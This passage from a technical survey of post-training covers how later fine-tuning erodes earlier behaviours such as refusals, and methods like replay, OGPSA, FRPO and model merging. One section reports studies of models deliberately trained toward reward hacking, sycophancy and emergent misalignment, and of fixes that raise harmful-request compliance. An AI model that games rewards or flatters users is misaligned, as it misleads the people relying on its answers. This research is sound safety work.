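Sequential training has practical advantages. In a mixed RL batch, every update has to wait for the slowest answer and the slowest check. Yang and colleagues needed about seven minutes on 384 processor cores to run the test programs for one batch, whereas a program can check a mathematical answer almost instantly. Each stage can also have its own settings. Yang and colleagues allowed answers of up to 118,000 tokens in their programming stage but only 16,000 in their preference stage. Finally, a developer can add a new behaviour to a finished model without repeating the earlier stages.

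Joint training keeps the earlier objective in the loss, so training can correct damage to the earlier behaviour as it appears. With sequential training, developers have to notice the damage and repair it later. However, joint training requires them to choose proportions for all the behaviours at once, and an objective with a strong signal can still dominate the others.

Direct comparisons of joint and sequential training have found little difference in the results. Plaut's joint models performed almost the same as his sequential ones, despite having much less data. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, refreshed sequential training scored less than a point higher than joint training.

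Nvidia's first model seems to be stronger evidence for training in sequence, though part of its lead over Alibaba's Qwen3-8B must come from other differences, such as the training data. It scored 80.1 on AIME 2025, compared with 67.3 for Qwen3-8B, which started from the same pretrained model but was trained on mixed domains during RL. Nvidia's model had already reached 72.8 after SFT, before any of the RL stages.

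Yang and colleagues combined joint and sequential training. They trained multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output together because the blend caused no regressions and the tasks took similar amounts of time to check. They trained on long documents separately because adding other tasks to that stage lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks. This is a sensible way to use measurements of interference, but a fair test of either approach would need several joint and several sequential runs with the same starting model, data and computing power.

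## How later training weakens behaviours taught earlier

Nvidia's developers planned their stages together and tested earlier skills after each one. But people often train a model further without stating what should happen to its earlier behaviour. A law firm may train a downloaded model on legal documents, or a developer may add a stage of mathematics training. If the model then refuses fewer harmful requests, whoever trained it did not intend the change and may not test for it.

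### Ordinary training and refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data could weaken its refusals. After such training, their Llama 2 models complied with harmful requests more often, so a customer could make a model less safe by accident.

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on newer models. They gave safety training to Mistral 7B and to Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Safety scores fell as the models moved further from their starting points. Every arithmetic example shows a request followed by a direct answer, which may teach some general compliance even though nothing in the data rewards helping with harmful requests. Training on Alpaca's general instructions also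 lowered safety scores, so the effect is not specific to mathematics.

This is evidence that a mild form of reasoning training can weaken safety. The effect of safety training on reasoning looks smaller in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, which trained two chat models on 10,000 safety examples. After SFT and then DPO, Qwen2.5-7B's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 34.18 to 30.98, but the test has only a few hundred questions, so the drop could be due to chance. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 22.90 to 26.94, but both scores are close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options. Instruction following declined far more, with IFEval scores falling from 64.33 to 51.94 for Qwen and from 67.28 to 43.25 for Llama. These results may not apply to models trained to write long chains of reasoning, which have more reasoning ability to lose.

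### What legal and medical training changes

Refusals are only one of the behaviours at risk. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, before and after training on mixtures of general and legal or medical data. Their suite adapts 28 benchmarks and sorts the results into three groups:

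- CAN covers what a model can do when prompted well, including knowledge, reasoning and working in several languages.
- WILL covers what it does by default, including whether it answers, how much relevant information it gives, and how long its answers are.
- HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions, uses tools, keeps to a format and remembers commitments across a conversation.

Each change is a percentage of the starting model's score, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as −10%. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on a broad knowledge test and 0.7% on IFEval. Its multilingual score fell by 16.4%, which a developer who ran only the other two tests would have missed.

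The next table shows changes after SFT on the legal mixture, averaged over the models in each family.

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant content covered | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length and detail of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Instruction following | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

Some of these changes may be welcome, since a law firm, for example, might prefer shorter answers without bullet points. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that the value of such changes depends on the application. The drop in relevant content is harder to justify, as is the 54.9% fall in Gemma's compliance with incomplete requests, which the models increasingly refused.

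DPO's average loss across the suite was under 3%, compared with 12.66% for SFT, and it stayed that low in a control run with matched training conditions. But DPO lowered multilingual scores by about 9% in the worst-affected families and made Llama models 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests.

Running DPO after SFT repaired part of the damage. Llama's coverage of relevant content went from 14.1% below the starting model to 4.8% above it, and its loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. Consistency across conversation turns recovered only partly. Like the recovery after Ding and colleagues' short refresh training, this suggests that SFT had suppressed some abilities without erasing them. But about 60% of the preference data was general, so DPO may also have retrained some abilities that SFT had damaged.

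Specialised data does not seem to be the main cause of the losses. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal mixture with an equal amount of general data from Tulu 3, a public post-training collection, some behaviours weakened less and others more.

### Counting the answers that change

An average can also hide losses within a single test. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) point out that knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore count how many questions go from right to wrong and how many go from wrong to right.

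Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and gets 70 right both before and after later training. These invented counts show how much can change underneath:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Later training can make a model lose 12 correct answers and gain 12 others, leaving its accuracy unchanged. If the lost answers are about drug doses and the gained ones are about geometry, this is a serious regression for a hospital that uses the model.

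Some of these changes are luck. With four options, a guess fails three times for every time it succeeds, so 30 wrong answers imply about 10 lucky ones. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance as

(1 − a) / (k − 1) · (1 − b),

where a is accuracy before training, b is accuracy after it and k is the number of options. In the example this is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%. Subtracting it from the observed 12% leaves 9%.

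The correction may be too small. It assumes that a question the model guessed correctly is no more likely to be wrong later than any other question. If the model instead guesses at the same 40 questions both times, three-quarters of its 10 lucky answers should turn wrong. That is 7.5% of the test, which leaves only 4.5%. Testing the unchanged model twice would show how many answers change without any training.

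Harmon and colleagues applied the count to nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 sub-benchmarks. They call a rate below 10% low, from 10% to 20% moderate, and above 20% high.

| Later training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Low |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, worst for culture and knowledge | Moderate, best in mathematics |
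| Reasoning training of a pretrained model | Mostly low, but moderate for knowledge and high for culture | Moderate to high in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Low, except in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Mixed | Mixed |

These losses are far smaller than those in most earlier experiments on forgetting, possibly because Harmon and colleagues studied released models, whose developers had presumably discarded the worst runs. In the last row, the OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mix, lost a small to moderate number of answers, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained narrowly on code, lost many. Some of the code models' losses were formatting errors. When the options were numbers, these models often replied with a number instead of the letter the test required.

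### Replaying earlier data

The oldest protection is replay, which mixes saved examples of the earlier behaviour into the later training data, so the later stage becomes a form of joint training. The developer chooses what share of the mixture the earlier examples make up.

Replaying a small amount of the earlier training data can help. Hou and colleagues describe continued pretraining of models with up to 10 billion parameters, in which a small share of the original text, together with a suitable learning-rate schedule, kept losses on that text close to negligible. Zhang and colleagues' best mixture also used replay, with one safety example per 100 task examples. Sabbaghi and colleagues had the safety-trained model write new responses for 5% of their safety data, then added these to the arithmetic data. Safety scores held up better during the arithmetic training, and this method does not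 require keeping the original answers.

Replay protects only the behaviours that the saved examples cover. If a developer replays refusals but no multilingual conversations, the model may still lose some of its multilingual ability. A company that downloads a model usually lacks its post-training data, so it has to guess which behaviours are at risk. Replay also takes up training time, and too much of it can prevent the model from learning the new behaviour.

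### Projecting updates away from general ability

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* introduces a method that alters the update instead of the data. OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment) estimates which directions in weight space matter for general ability, then removes those directions from each safety update. In its main experiments it works as follows:

1. Take small batches from two reference sets, one about helpfulness and one about truthfulness, and compute a loss gradient on each, g₁ and g₂.
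2. Scale g₁ to length 1, which gives u₁. Subtract from g₂ the part that lies along u₁, and scale the remainder to length 1, which gives u₂.
3. Compute the gradient of the safety loss, g, and remove its components along both directions: g̃ = g − (g · u₁) u₁ − (g · u₂) u₂.
4. Update the weights with g̃ in place of g. Repeat the first two steps every few updates, because the gradients change as the model moves.

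In an invented model with two weights, the reference gradient is (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8), and the safety gradient is (1, −2). The dot product of the two gradients is −5, so a safety step of size α raises the reference loss by about 5α. The safety gradient's component along u is −1, and removing it gives (1.6, −1.2). To first order, a step of size α along this new gradient leaves the reference loss unchanged and lowers the safety loss by 4α instead of 5α, a fifth less.

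The projection removes any component along u, whether positive or negative. If the safety and reference gradients pointed in similar directions, OGPSA would lose an improvement in general ability that an ordinary update would have made as a side effect.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B after safety SFT. StrongREJECT measures how safely a model handles harmful requests, and SimpleQA tests short factual answers. Higher is better on all three tests.

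| Training | StrongREJECT | SimpleQA | IFEval | Time | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.83 | 3.33 | 64.33 | – | – |
| Safety SFT | 90.48 | 0.79 | 57.30 | 1 h 49 min | 4.0 million |
| With 10,000 general examples | 70.38 | 3.47 | 53.42 | 4 h 5 min | 25.2 million |
| With OGPSA | 87.37 | 3.61 | 63.03 | 2 h 56 min | 4.4 million |

OGPSA kept nearly all of the safety gain and most of the general ability, but took 61% longer than plain SFT. Replaying general data lost almost half of the safety gain. The comparison puts replay at a disadvantage because the general examples were long and made up about 84% of the tokens. A smaller share might have preserved more of the safety gain.

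The benefit was less clear for Llama-3.1-8B. After SFT and DPO, OGPSA recovered about 60% of the loss on IFEval, but safety scores fell from 99.87 to 94.48 on StrongREJECT and from 59.40 to 45.80 on WildChat prompts.

OGPSA protects the abilities represented in its reference data. Qwen's SimpleQA score after DPO was 1.94 with only the helpfulness set and 3.35 with both sets. About 100 to 200 examples per set were enough, but a developer still has to know which abilities to include.

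The directions also go out of date. When the developers computed them only once, SimpleQA ended at 1.50, no better than without projection. This fits the curvature account, in which a conflict can develop during training. It is less clear why removing two directions from a space of billions of dimensions should help so much, given that other researchers have measured near-zero cosines between objectives. Measuring how much of each safety gradient the projection removes would help settle this.

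### Training the first stage to withstand later changes

Replay and projection work only if whoever does the later training uses them. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead change the earlier stage, so that the behaviour survives later training by people who take no precautions. Their method, FRPO (fine-tuning robust policy optimization), assumes that later training will produce some model Q within a KL distance ρ of the current model π, averaged over prompts. It trains π to maximise the lowest average reward that any such Q could get.

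That worst case has a simple form. Q lowers the reward most, for a given distance, by making low-scoring answers more common:

Q(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(−r(y)/λ).

A smaller λ corresponds to a larger distance ρ. Substituting this Q back into the problem, and treating λ as a fixed setting, leaves a quantity that depends only on the current model's own answers:

−λ · log( average of exp(−r/λ) under π ).

FRPO maximises the average of this expression over prompts, minus the usual KL penalty. When λ is very large, the expression becomes the ordinary average reward. At smaller values of λ, it is lower than that average by roughly the variance of the rewards divided by 2λ.

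Suppose model A earns a reward of 0.8 for every answer, while model B earns 1 for 90% of its answers and 0 for the rest. Under ordinary RL, B scores higher because its average reward is 0.9. With λ = 0.2, the FRPO objective is 0.80 for A and only 0.45 for B, because a small change to the model in later training could make B's failures common. FRPO also gives more weight than ordinary RL to prompts on which the model rarely fails. With rewards of 0 and 1 and the same λ, an improvement counts about 1.9 times as much as under ordinary RL if the model fails 10% of the time, but only 0.4 times as much if it fails half the time.

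The clearest results come from mathematics, where Sabbaghi and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, using either GRPO or FRPO, then fine-tuned each copy on 25,000 programming examples.

| First-stage method | MATH-500 before programming | MATH-500 after | MBPP+ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
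| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.2 | 73.4 | 59.3 | 61.7 |

With λ = 2, the loss in mathematics shrank from 30.7 points to 8.5 and the model learned programming equally well, so the same later training need not cause the larger loss. The results do not vary smoothly with λ, though. The dip at 0.5 suggests that the first stage varies from run to run, and the averages cover only repeats of the programming stage.

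FRPO also preserved refusals better than GRPO when Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B were later trained on Alpaca or GSM8K. The two Mistral models then scored about the same on GSM8K (56.2 for FRPO and 55.5 for GRPO), so FRPO did not preserve safety by preventing the model from learning the new task. During later RL for helpfulness, smaller values of λ kept the model safer but made it slightly less helpful.

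FRPO adds no significant computation to GRPO, but the developer must choose λ. Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest setting it to the standard deviation of the rewards divided by √(2ρ). This gave about 0.2 for safety and 2 for mathematics, close to the best values they found. The formula is better treated as a rule of thumb, because its derivation measures ρ over whole answers but they used per-token distances. Developers also have to apply FRPO before release, so it doesn't help someone who has already downloaded a model trained without it.

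### Why estimates of the loss differ

How far training moves a model explains much of the disagreement. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that safety fell steadily as KL distance grew, and that helpfulness collapsed in every model they tested at a distance of around 0.3 per token. A higher learning rate moves a model further in the same number of steps. When they raised the rate tenfold while training Mistral on Alpaca, safety fell slightly more and helpfulness fell much more.

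How far training moves the model may also explain part of the gap between SFT and DPO in CapTrack, since DPO penalises movement away from its reference model. Comparing the two at equal gains in legal skill would be a fairer test. Methods that limit movement also limit what the model learns. Thede and colleagues tried LoRA and merging, which averages the weights of the models from before and after training. Both reduced forgetting, but only with smaller legal gains. Later training that achieves little can also leave earlier behaviour intact because it barely moves the model, as may have happened in the helpfulness stage for Plaut's agents.

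How much a model loses also varies with the starting model. Qwen lost less than Llama and Gemma on most of CapTrack's measures but was vulnerable in multilingual tasks, and Mistral lost its refusals faster than Qwen did. The evidence on model size is mixed. Larger models generally lost less in the tests by Harmon and colleagues and by Sabbaghi and colleagues, but CapTrack found no consistent pattern, and Hou and colleagues cite a study in which forgetting increased with size between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

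The effect of the training method on forgetting is less clear than some surveys suggest. Hou and colleagues report that RL on a model's own answers causes less forgetting than training on fixed examples. Harmon and colleagues saw similar patterns of forgetting after reasoning training with either method, although the models they compared also differed in data and scale.

The way a model is tested can create or hide an apparent loss. When Harmon and colleagues gave plain prompts to models specialised for code, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, because they put their answers inside code. The loss was much smaller when the prompt included a few worked examples. The examples showed the answer format but did not supply the facts, so the models still had the knowledge, although a user who typed a plain question would have struggled to get it.

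## Whether the effects of separate fixes add up

A developer who finds several regressions after fine-tuning may repair each one separately, perhaps by training on extra refusals for safety and adding a short DPO stage for instruction following. Testing each fix alone doesn't show how a model with both will behave. Each change in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o had looked beneficial on its own.

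### The four-model experiment

Two fixes are additive for a behaviour if together they change its score by the sum of their separate effects. If Δ stands for the change from the starting model, the interaction of fixes A and B is

I = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B).

Measuring I requires four models that share a starting point: one with neither fix, one with A, one with B and one with both. Developers often lack the model with only B, because they release A and later add B. They can then measure what B does on top of A, but not whether B would have done more without A.

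Medical researchers use the same factorial design. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) re-examines a trial of two kinds of text message meant to help people quit. Each kind was less effective when people also received the other, which is called an antagonistic interaction.

*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), which tests add-ons for AI agents, uses the term "absorption" for cases where both fixes help but the pair does little better than the stronger one alone. A developer can then drop the weaker fix and lose little performance. The paper also describes "activation", where neither fix helps alone but the pair does. A developer who tested these fixes one at a time would reject both.

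### The answer depends on the scale

Suppose four models correctly refuse these invented shares of harmful requests:

| Model | Correct refusals | Odds of refusing | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fix | 60% | 1.50 | 0.405 |
| A only | 80% | 4.00 | 1.386 |
| B only | 75% | 3.00 | 1.099 |
| Both | 89% | 8.09 | 2.091 |

In percentages, A adds 20 points and B adds 15, so the pair would reach 95% if the effects added up. It reaches 89%, so I is −6 points. In log-odds, A adds 0.981 and B adds 0.693, which together would bring the pair to 2.079, or 88.9%. The effects are almost exactly additive on this scale.

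The answer changes again when we count failures. Fix A alone removes half of them, and fix B alone removes three-eighths. If each fix removed the same share of failures whether or not the other was present, 12.5% of requests would still get a wrong answer with both. The actual figure is 11%, which is slightly better.

Percentage points are useful to a developer who wants to know how many harmful answers users will see. Log-odds are better for comparing how strongly each fix acts, because a score near 100% can rise by only a few percentage points. The developer should choose the scale before seeing the results. Changing the scale can't remove every interaction. If fix A helps alone but does harm when fix B is present, the two interact on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

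Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects, because the estimate of I combines the errors of four scores. If each model in the example answered its own set of 500 prompts, the margin of error on I would be about 7 points, which is more than the 6-point shortfall. Giving all four models the same prompts usually narrows the margin, but the scores would still vary between training runs.

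### Editing, unlearning and compression in pairs

The first systematic study of combined fixes appears to be that of Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*. They tested 417 combinations, mainly on Llama-3 8B, drawn from three kinds of change to a finished model:

- Knowledge editing changes the answers to particular factual questions. They made 50 edits at a time with ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA or MEMIT, which calculates changes to selected layers.
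- Unlearning tries to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. On the four-option test they used, complete success means falling to 25%, the score for guessing.
- Compression makes a model cheaper to run, either by setting some weights to zero (pruning) or by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantisation).

They applied each pair in both orders and scored how well each fix worked, from 0 to 1. Order-free error is 1 minus the score in the better order. The printed formula uses the worse order, but the paper's description and tables match the better one. Order sensitivity is the gap between the scores in the two orders. Both measures can also cover a range of settings, such as increasing levels of compression.

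The table shows edit success with 25% of weights pruned or with 4-bit quantisation. The last two columns are derived from the two measures.

| Editing method and other change | Order-free error | Order sensitivity | Better order | Worse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, unlearning by RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LoRA, unlearning by gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| MEMIT, pruning by SparseGPT | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
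| MEMIT, pruning by Wanda | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| LoRA, quantisation by AWQ | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| LoRA, quantisation by GPTQ | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

How well editing and unlearning combined depended heavily on the method. RMU, which disturbs the model's internal representations of hazardous text, left edits made with LoRA intact whichever was applied first. Gradient difference, which trains the model to predict hazardous text less well while preserving its predictions on other text, reduced edit success by more than half in one of the two orders.

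Compression generally made editing and unlearning less successful, and the best order varied. Edits usually survived better when made after pruning, but unlearning usually worked better before it. With gradient difference and SparseGPT, accuracy on the hazardous questions ended at 28% when unlearning came first and 50% when pruning did. For quantisation, editing worked better before GPTQ but after AWQ. When compression came first, the model was also compressed again afterwards, because most of these compression methods require decompressing the model before changing it.

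Many of these effects did not show up on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The order in which MEMIT and Wanda were applied made no measurable difference to MMLU scores but changed edit success by 0.24. Most patterns also held in two other models, from Mistral and Yi, although the results for combining editing with compression varied more.

Neither of these measures is the interaction I. Order-free error compares the pair's result with a perfect score, so a fix that is weak on its own produces a high error even if the other fix doesn't weaken it. The tests of editing with unlearning were also fairly easy, because the edited facts were mostly unrelated to the hazardous material.

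No study as broad as that of Kolbeinsson and colleagues seems to have combined behavioural fixes, such as training against sycophancy and training on refusals. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) searches for side effects of editing, unlearning and reasoning distillation, but examines one intervention at a time. The closest evidence comes from merging separately trained models.

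### Adding separately trained weight changes

Merging combines what two models have learned by arithmetic on their weights. Unlike distillation from earlier checkpoints, it needs no further training. If θ₀ is the starting model and θ_A the model after training on A, the difference τ_A = θ_A − θ₀ is called a task vector. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) gives the general formula for two vectors, with a separate strength λ for each:

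θ_merged = θ₀ + λ_A · τ_A + λ_B · τ_B.

Setting both strengths to 1 gives the plain sum. Setting both to 0.5 gives the average of the two models, which halves any change that only one of them made.

Adding the weight changes need not add their effects. If the loss on some behaviour is close to quadratic around θ₀, with Hessian H, the interaction in that loss under a plain sum is

τ_Aᵀ H τ_B.

This resembles the inner product of the two vectors, except that weights to which the loss is more sensitive count for more. Without its small first-order terms, the mathematics loss in the earlier two-weight example is 50a² + 0.5b², and the question-answering update of (0.1, 0.5) raises it by 0.625. A second update of (0.1, −0.02) is orthogonal to the first and raises the loss by 0.500 on its own. Together they raise it by 2.115, almost twice the sum of their separate effects, because both move the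 sensitive weight a in the same direction by the same amount, and doubling that movement quadruples its contribution to the loss.

The more familiar problem is a sign conflict, in which one vector raises a weight and the other lowers it. A method called TIES tries to limit the resulting cancellation. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, describes it in three steps:

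1. Set the smallest changes in each task vector to zero.
2. For each weight, choose the sign with the greater total size across the vectors.
3. Average only the changes that have the chosen sign.

These invented changes to three weights show the effect:

| Change in A | Change in B | Plain sum | Average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.040 | +0.020 | +0.060 | +0.030 | +0.030 |
| +0.030 | −0.020 | +0.010 | +0.005 | +0.030 |
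| +0.001 | −0.030 | −0.029 | −0.0145 | −0.030 |

In the second row, the plain sum keeps only a third of A's change and reverses B's. TIES keeps all of A's change and discards B's. This works well if B depended little on that weight, but the size of a change is an imperfect guide to its importance. A sign conflict harms the combined model only when cancelling or discarding a change noticeably affects behaviour.

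### Models trained with RL and with SFT

The training method affects how well two models merge. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (ICLR 2026), Ren, Lu and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each on one of five tasks, using either SFT or GRPO, and then merged them in pairs. The table shows each specialist's score and its average score on the same task after merging with TIES.

| Task | SFT alone | SFT merged | RL alone | RL merged |
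|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 56.8 | 64.6 | 63.3 |
| Code | 60.5 | 58.0 | 65.6 | 64.3 |
| Instruction following | 63.9 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 | 35.8 | 85.2 | 64.6 |
| Ranking documents | 52.8 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 53.1 |

The average score fell by 7% for RL and 23% for SFT. (Ren and colleagues report 19% for SFT, but their starting average doesn't match the five scores.) RL lost slightly more than SFT on ranking. Its overall advantage also appeared with three other merging methods, two other RL algorithms and two other base models.

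The SFT models had changed much more than the RL models. In mathematics, the length of the task vector was 6.50 after SFT and 0.78 after RL. But length alone doesn't explain the damage. Ren and colleagues found that moving an SFT model towards the merged model made it clearly worse, while moving it the same distance in a random direction barely changed its performance.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, attribute the difference between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) largely to RL's updates for different tasks being closer to orthogonal. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and code. The cosine similarity between the weight changes for different tasks was around 0.00001 after RL and 0.1 or more after SFT.

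Their explanation starts from the way GRPO scores several answers to one prompt. For G answers, the gradient is

g = (1/G) · Σ A_k · S_k,

where A_k is the advantage of answer k and S_k is the direction that makes it more likely. The advantages add up to zero, so any part that all the S_k share cancels out. If every sampled answer uses the same layout, for example, the update gives the layout no push. SFT keeps the shared part, which can be large and can overlap between tasks.

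From this, Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the inner product of two tasks' gradients. For RL the bound depends on how much the S_k vary within a group, and for SFT on their full size. The inner product can be small because both gradients are short, so the bound doesn't prove that they are orthogonal. Zhu and colleagues base the claim of orthogonality on the measured cosines and on an argument that independent directions in a very large space are usually almost orthogonal. The gradient directions of two tasks that use the same parts of a network may not be independent.

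They also merged four specialists by plain sum. The gains are averages over six benchmarks, in points above the starting model.

| Model size and training | Specialists' gain | Merged model's gain | Share of specialists' score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, SFT | +5.5 | −9.2 | 65.4% |
| 1.5 billion, RL | +9.3 | +6.6 | 94.2% |
| 7 billion, SFT | +3.8 | −16.4 | 66.6% |
| 7 billion, RL | +6.5 | +3.3 | 95.1% |

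The last column overstates how well merging worked, because the starting models would keep 80% and 90% of the specialists' scores without any training. The merged RL models kept 71% of the specialists' gain at the smaller size and 51% at the larger. They still did far better than the merged SFT models, which were worse than the starting models. Training one model on all four tasks with RL produced larger gains than the plain sum, 8.9 and 5.6 points. A short round of further training on 5% of the examples raised the merged models' gains to 10.7 and 8.0 points.

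However, in *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) merged publicly released models and found that pairs trained with RL merged badly even though their updates were nearly orthogonal. Averaging two 7-billion-parameter models that scored 72.54 and 80.06 on a mathematics test produced a model that scored 63.02, below the 71.48 of the model both were trained from. One RL pair, a mathematics model and a code model, had sign conflicts in only 1.92% of weights, but averaging them still cut the score on a coding test from the code model's 36.58 to 15.24.

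Wu and colleagues also report that SFT pairs often merged well. One SFT pair scored 71.52 and 45.54 on the mathematics test, and the model made by averaging them scored 71.92, far above the mean of the two scores but barely above the stronger model's. The released models also differed in training data and algorithm. Ren and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues compared models with a shared starting point and similar training, so their results are better evidence of the effect of RL itself. The results of Wu and colleagues are a reason not to assume that any two RL models will merge well.

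Differences in how sensitive a model's output is to each weight may explain some of the failures. Where two changes to a weight conflicted, Wu and colleagues kept the one from the model whose output was more sensitive to that weight. With some further adjustments, this raised the merged model's score from 63.02 to 70.78, compared with 63.52 when they left out the sensitivity step. This fits the formula τ_Aᵀ H τ_B, in which a few sensitive weights can matter more than the overall angle between the vectors.

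McClendon compared merging with joint RL. He trained one Qwen3-8B specialist on easy tasks from AppWorld, which tests agents in simulated apps, another on harder tasks, and a third model on both. The merged and jointly trained models all completed between 12% and 16% of 168 test tasks, with no significant difference. With scores this low, the comparison could miss a real difference, and the merged models did worse on a measure that gave partial credit. The two specialists' vectors had a cosine of only 0.06 to 0.10, so their signs agreed about half the time, as they would by chance. TIES therefore often selects between two unrelated changes by size alone.

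### A fix that strengthens another failure

Even a single fix can reduce one failure and worsen another. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a request. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven forms of this training on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains a model to give the same answer it gave to a neutral prompt when a misleading cue is added. In one neutral prompt, the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the version with the cue, the user suggests 14 and asks whether that is right. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead makes the model's internal activations on the two prompts more alike.

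Each entry in the table is the change in how often the models misbehaved, in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

| Failure trained into the model | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
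| Reliance on a misleading pattern in reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT increased sycophancy in 18 of the 20 runs. The increase under BCT was less regular and could be due to chance. Sycophancy probably increased because the model supplies its own training target. If it is already sycophantic, its answers to neutral prompts may contain the same fault, and consistency training then spreads it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) found that ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy in ordinary models, whose answers to neutral prompts are usually sound.

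The effect also depended on earlier training. In Africa and Mani's experiments with Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in pretrained models and lowered it by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned versions. If instruction tuning and consistency training are treated as two fixes, their interaction is −20 points. A negative value is good here because it means less sycophancy than the sum of the separate effects would predict. A developer who tested only the instruction-tuned models would miss the risk of applying consistency training to a pretrained model.

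Five other methods have the model generate answers, then select, score or revise them for further training. One of them, self-refinement, raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. In a control run, training on the model's own unselected answers lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points and still reduced reward hacking by 7.1. Selection or revision therefore seems to cause the rise in sycophancy, while training on the model's own text explains some of the improvement in other behaviours.

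Africa and Mani trained each failure into a separate model, so they have shown that the same fix can reduce one failure and increase another, but not that both happen at once in a single model. However, they found that compliance with harmful requests on StrongREJECT increased as a side effect in 489 of 494 runs, with the average rising from 0.003 to 0.113.

### How many combinations ten fixes create

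Measuring every pairwise interaction among ten fixes takes 56 models: the starting model, ten with one fix and 45 (10 × 9 / 2) with two. Testing every combination of fixes takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models. If the fixes are training stages and their order matters, the pairs alone take 101 models, and testing every possible sequence of up to ten stages takes 9,864,101.

Testing all the pairs also creates false alarms. With 20 behaviours, there are 900 interactions to estimate. If none were real, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 45 of them. A developer should repeat the runs behind the largest apparent interactions before acting on them.

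A test of three fixes can also mislead if it only compares their combined effect with the sum of their separate effects. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) calls this difference the three-way interaction, but it also includes the three pairwise interactions, so a large value may come entirely from one pair.

Training a planned subset of the possible combinations can reduce the number of runs needed. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used this approach to test five components of small language models, and the gains mostly added up. The largest pairwise contrast was 0.0122 nats, the unit of its loss, which means that adding one component changed the benefit of the other by about 0.024 nats. However, the design can't separate each pairwise effect from an interaction among the other three components. One component had almost no average benefit, but the study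 didn't train the full model without it, so the results don't show whether removing it would help.

For a release with ten fixes, the most useful comparison is often between the full model and ten versions that each omit one fix. This shows whether each fix still helps alongside the others. If a fix has become harmful, the developer can test it in smaller combinations to find which of the other nine is responsible.

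## Finding regressions before a model is released

A developer who can't train every combination of fixes can still test the one model due for release. A regression gate consists of a fixed set of tests, a comparison with an earlier model, and a rule for when a lower score means rejection. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) from earlier testing periods, then added new rounds of automated attacks.

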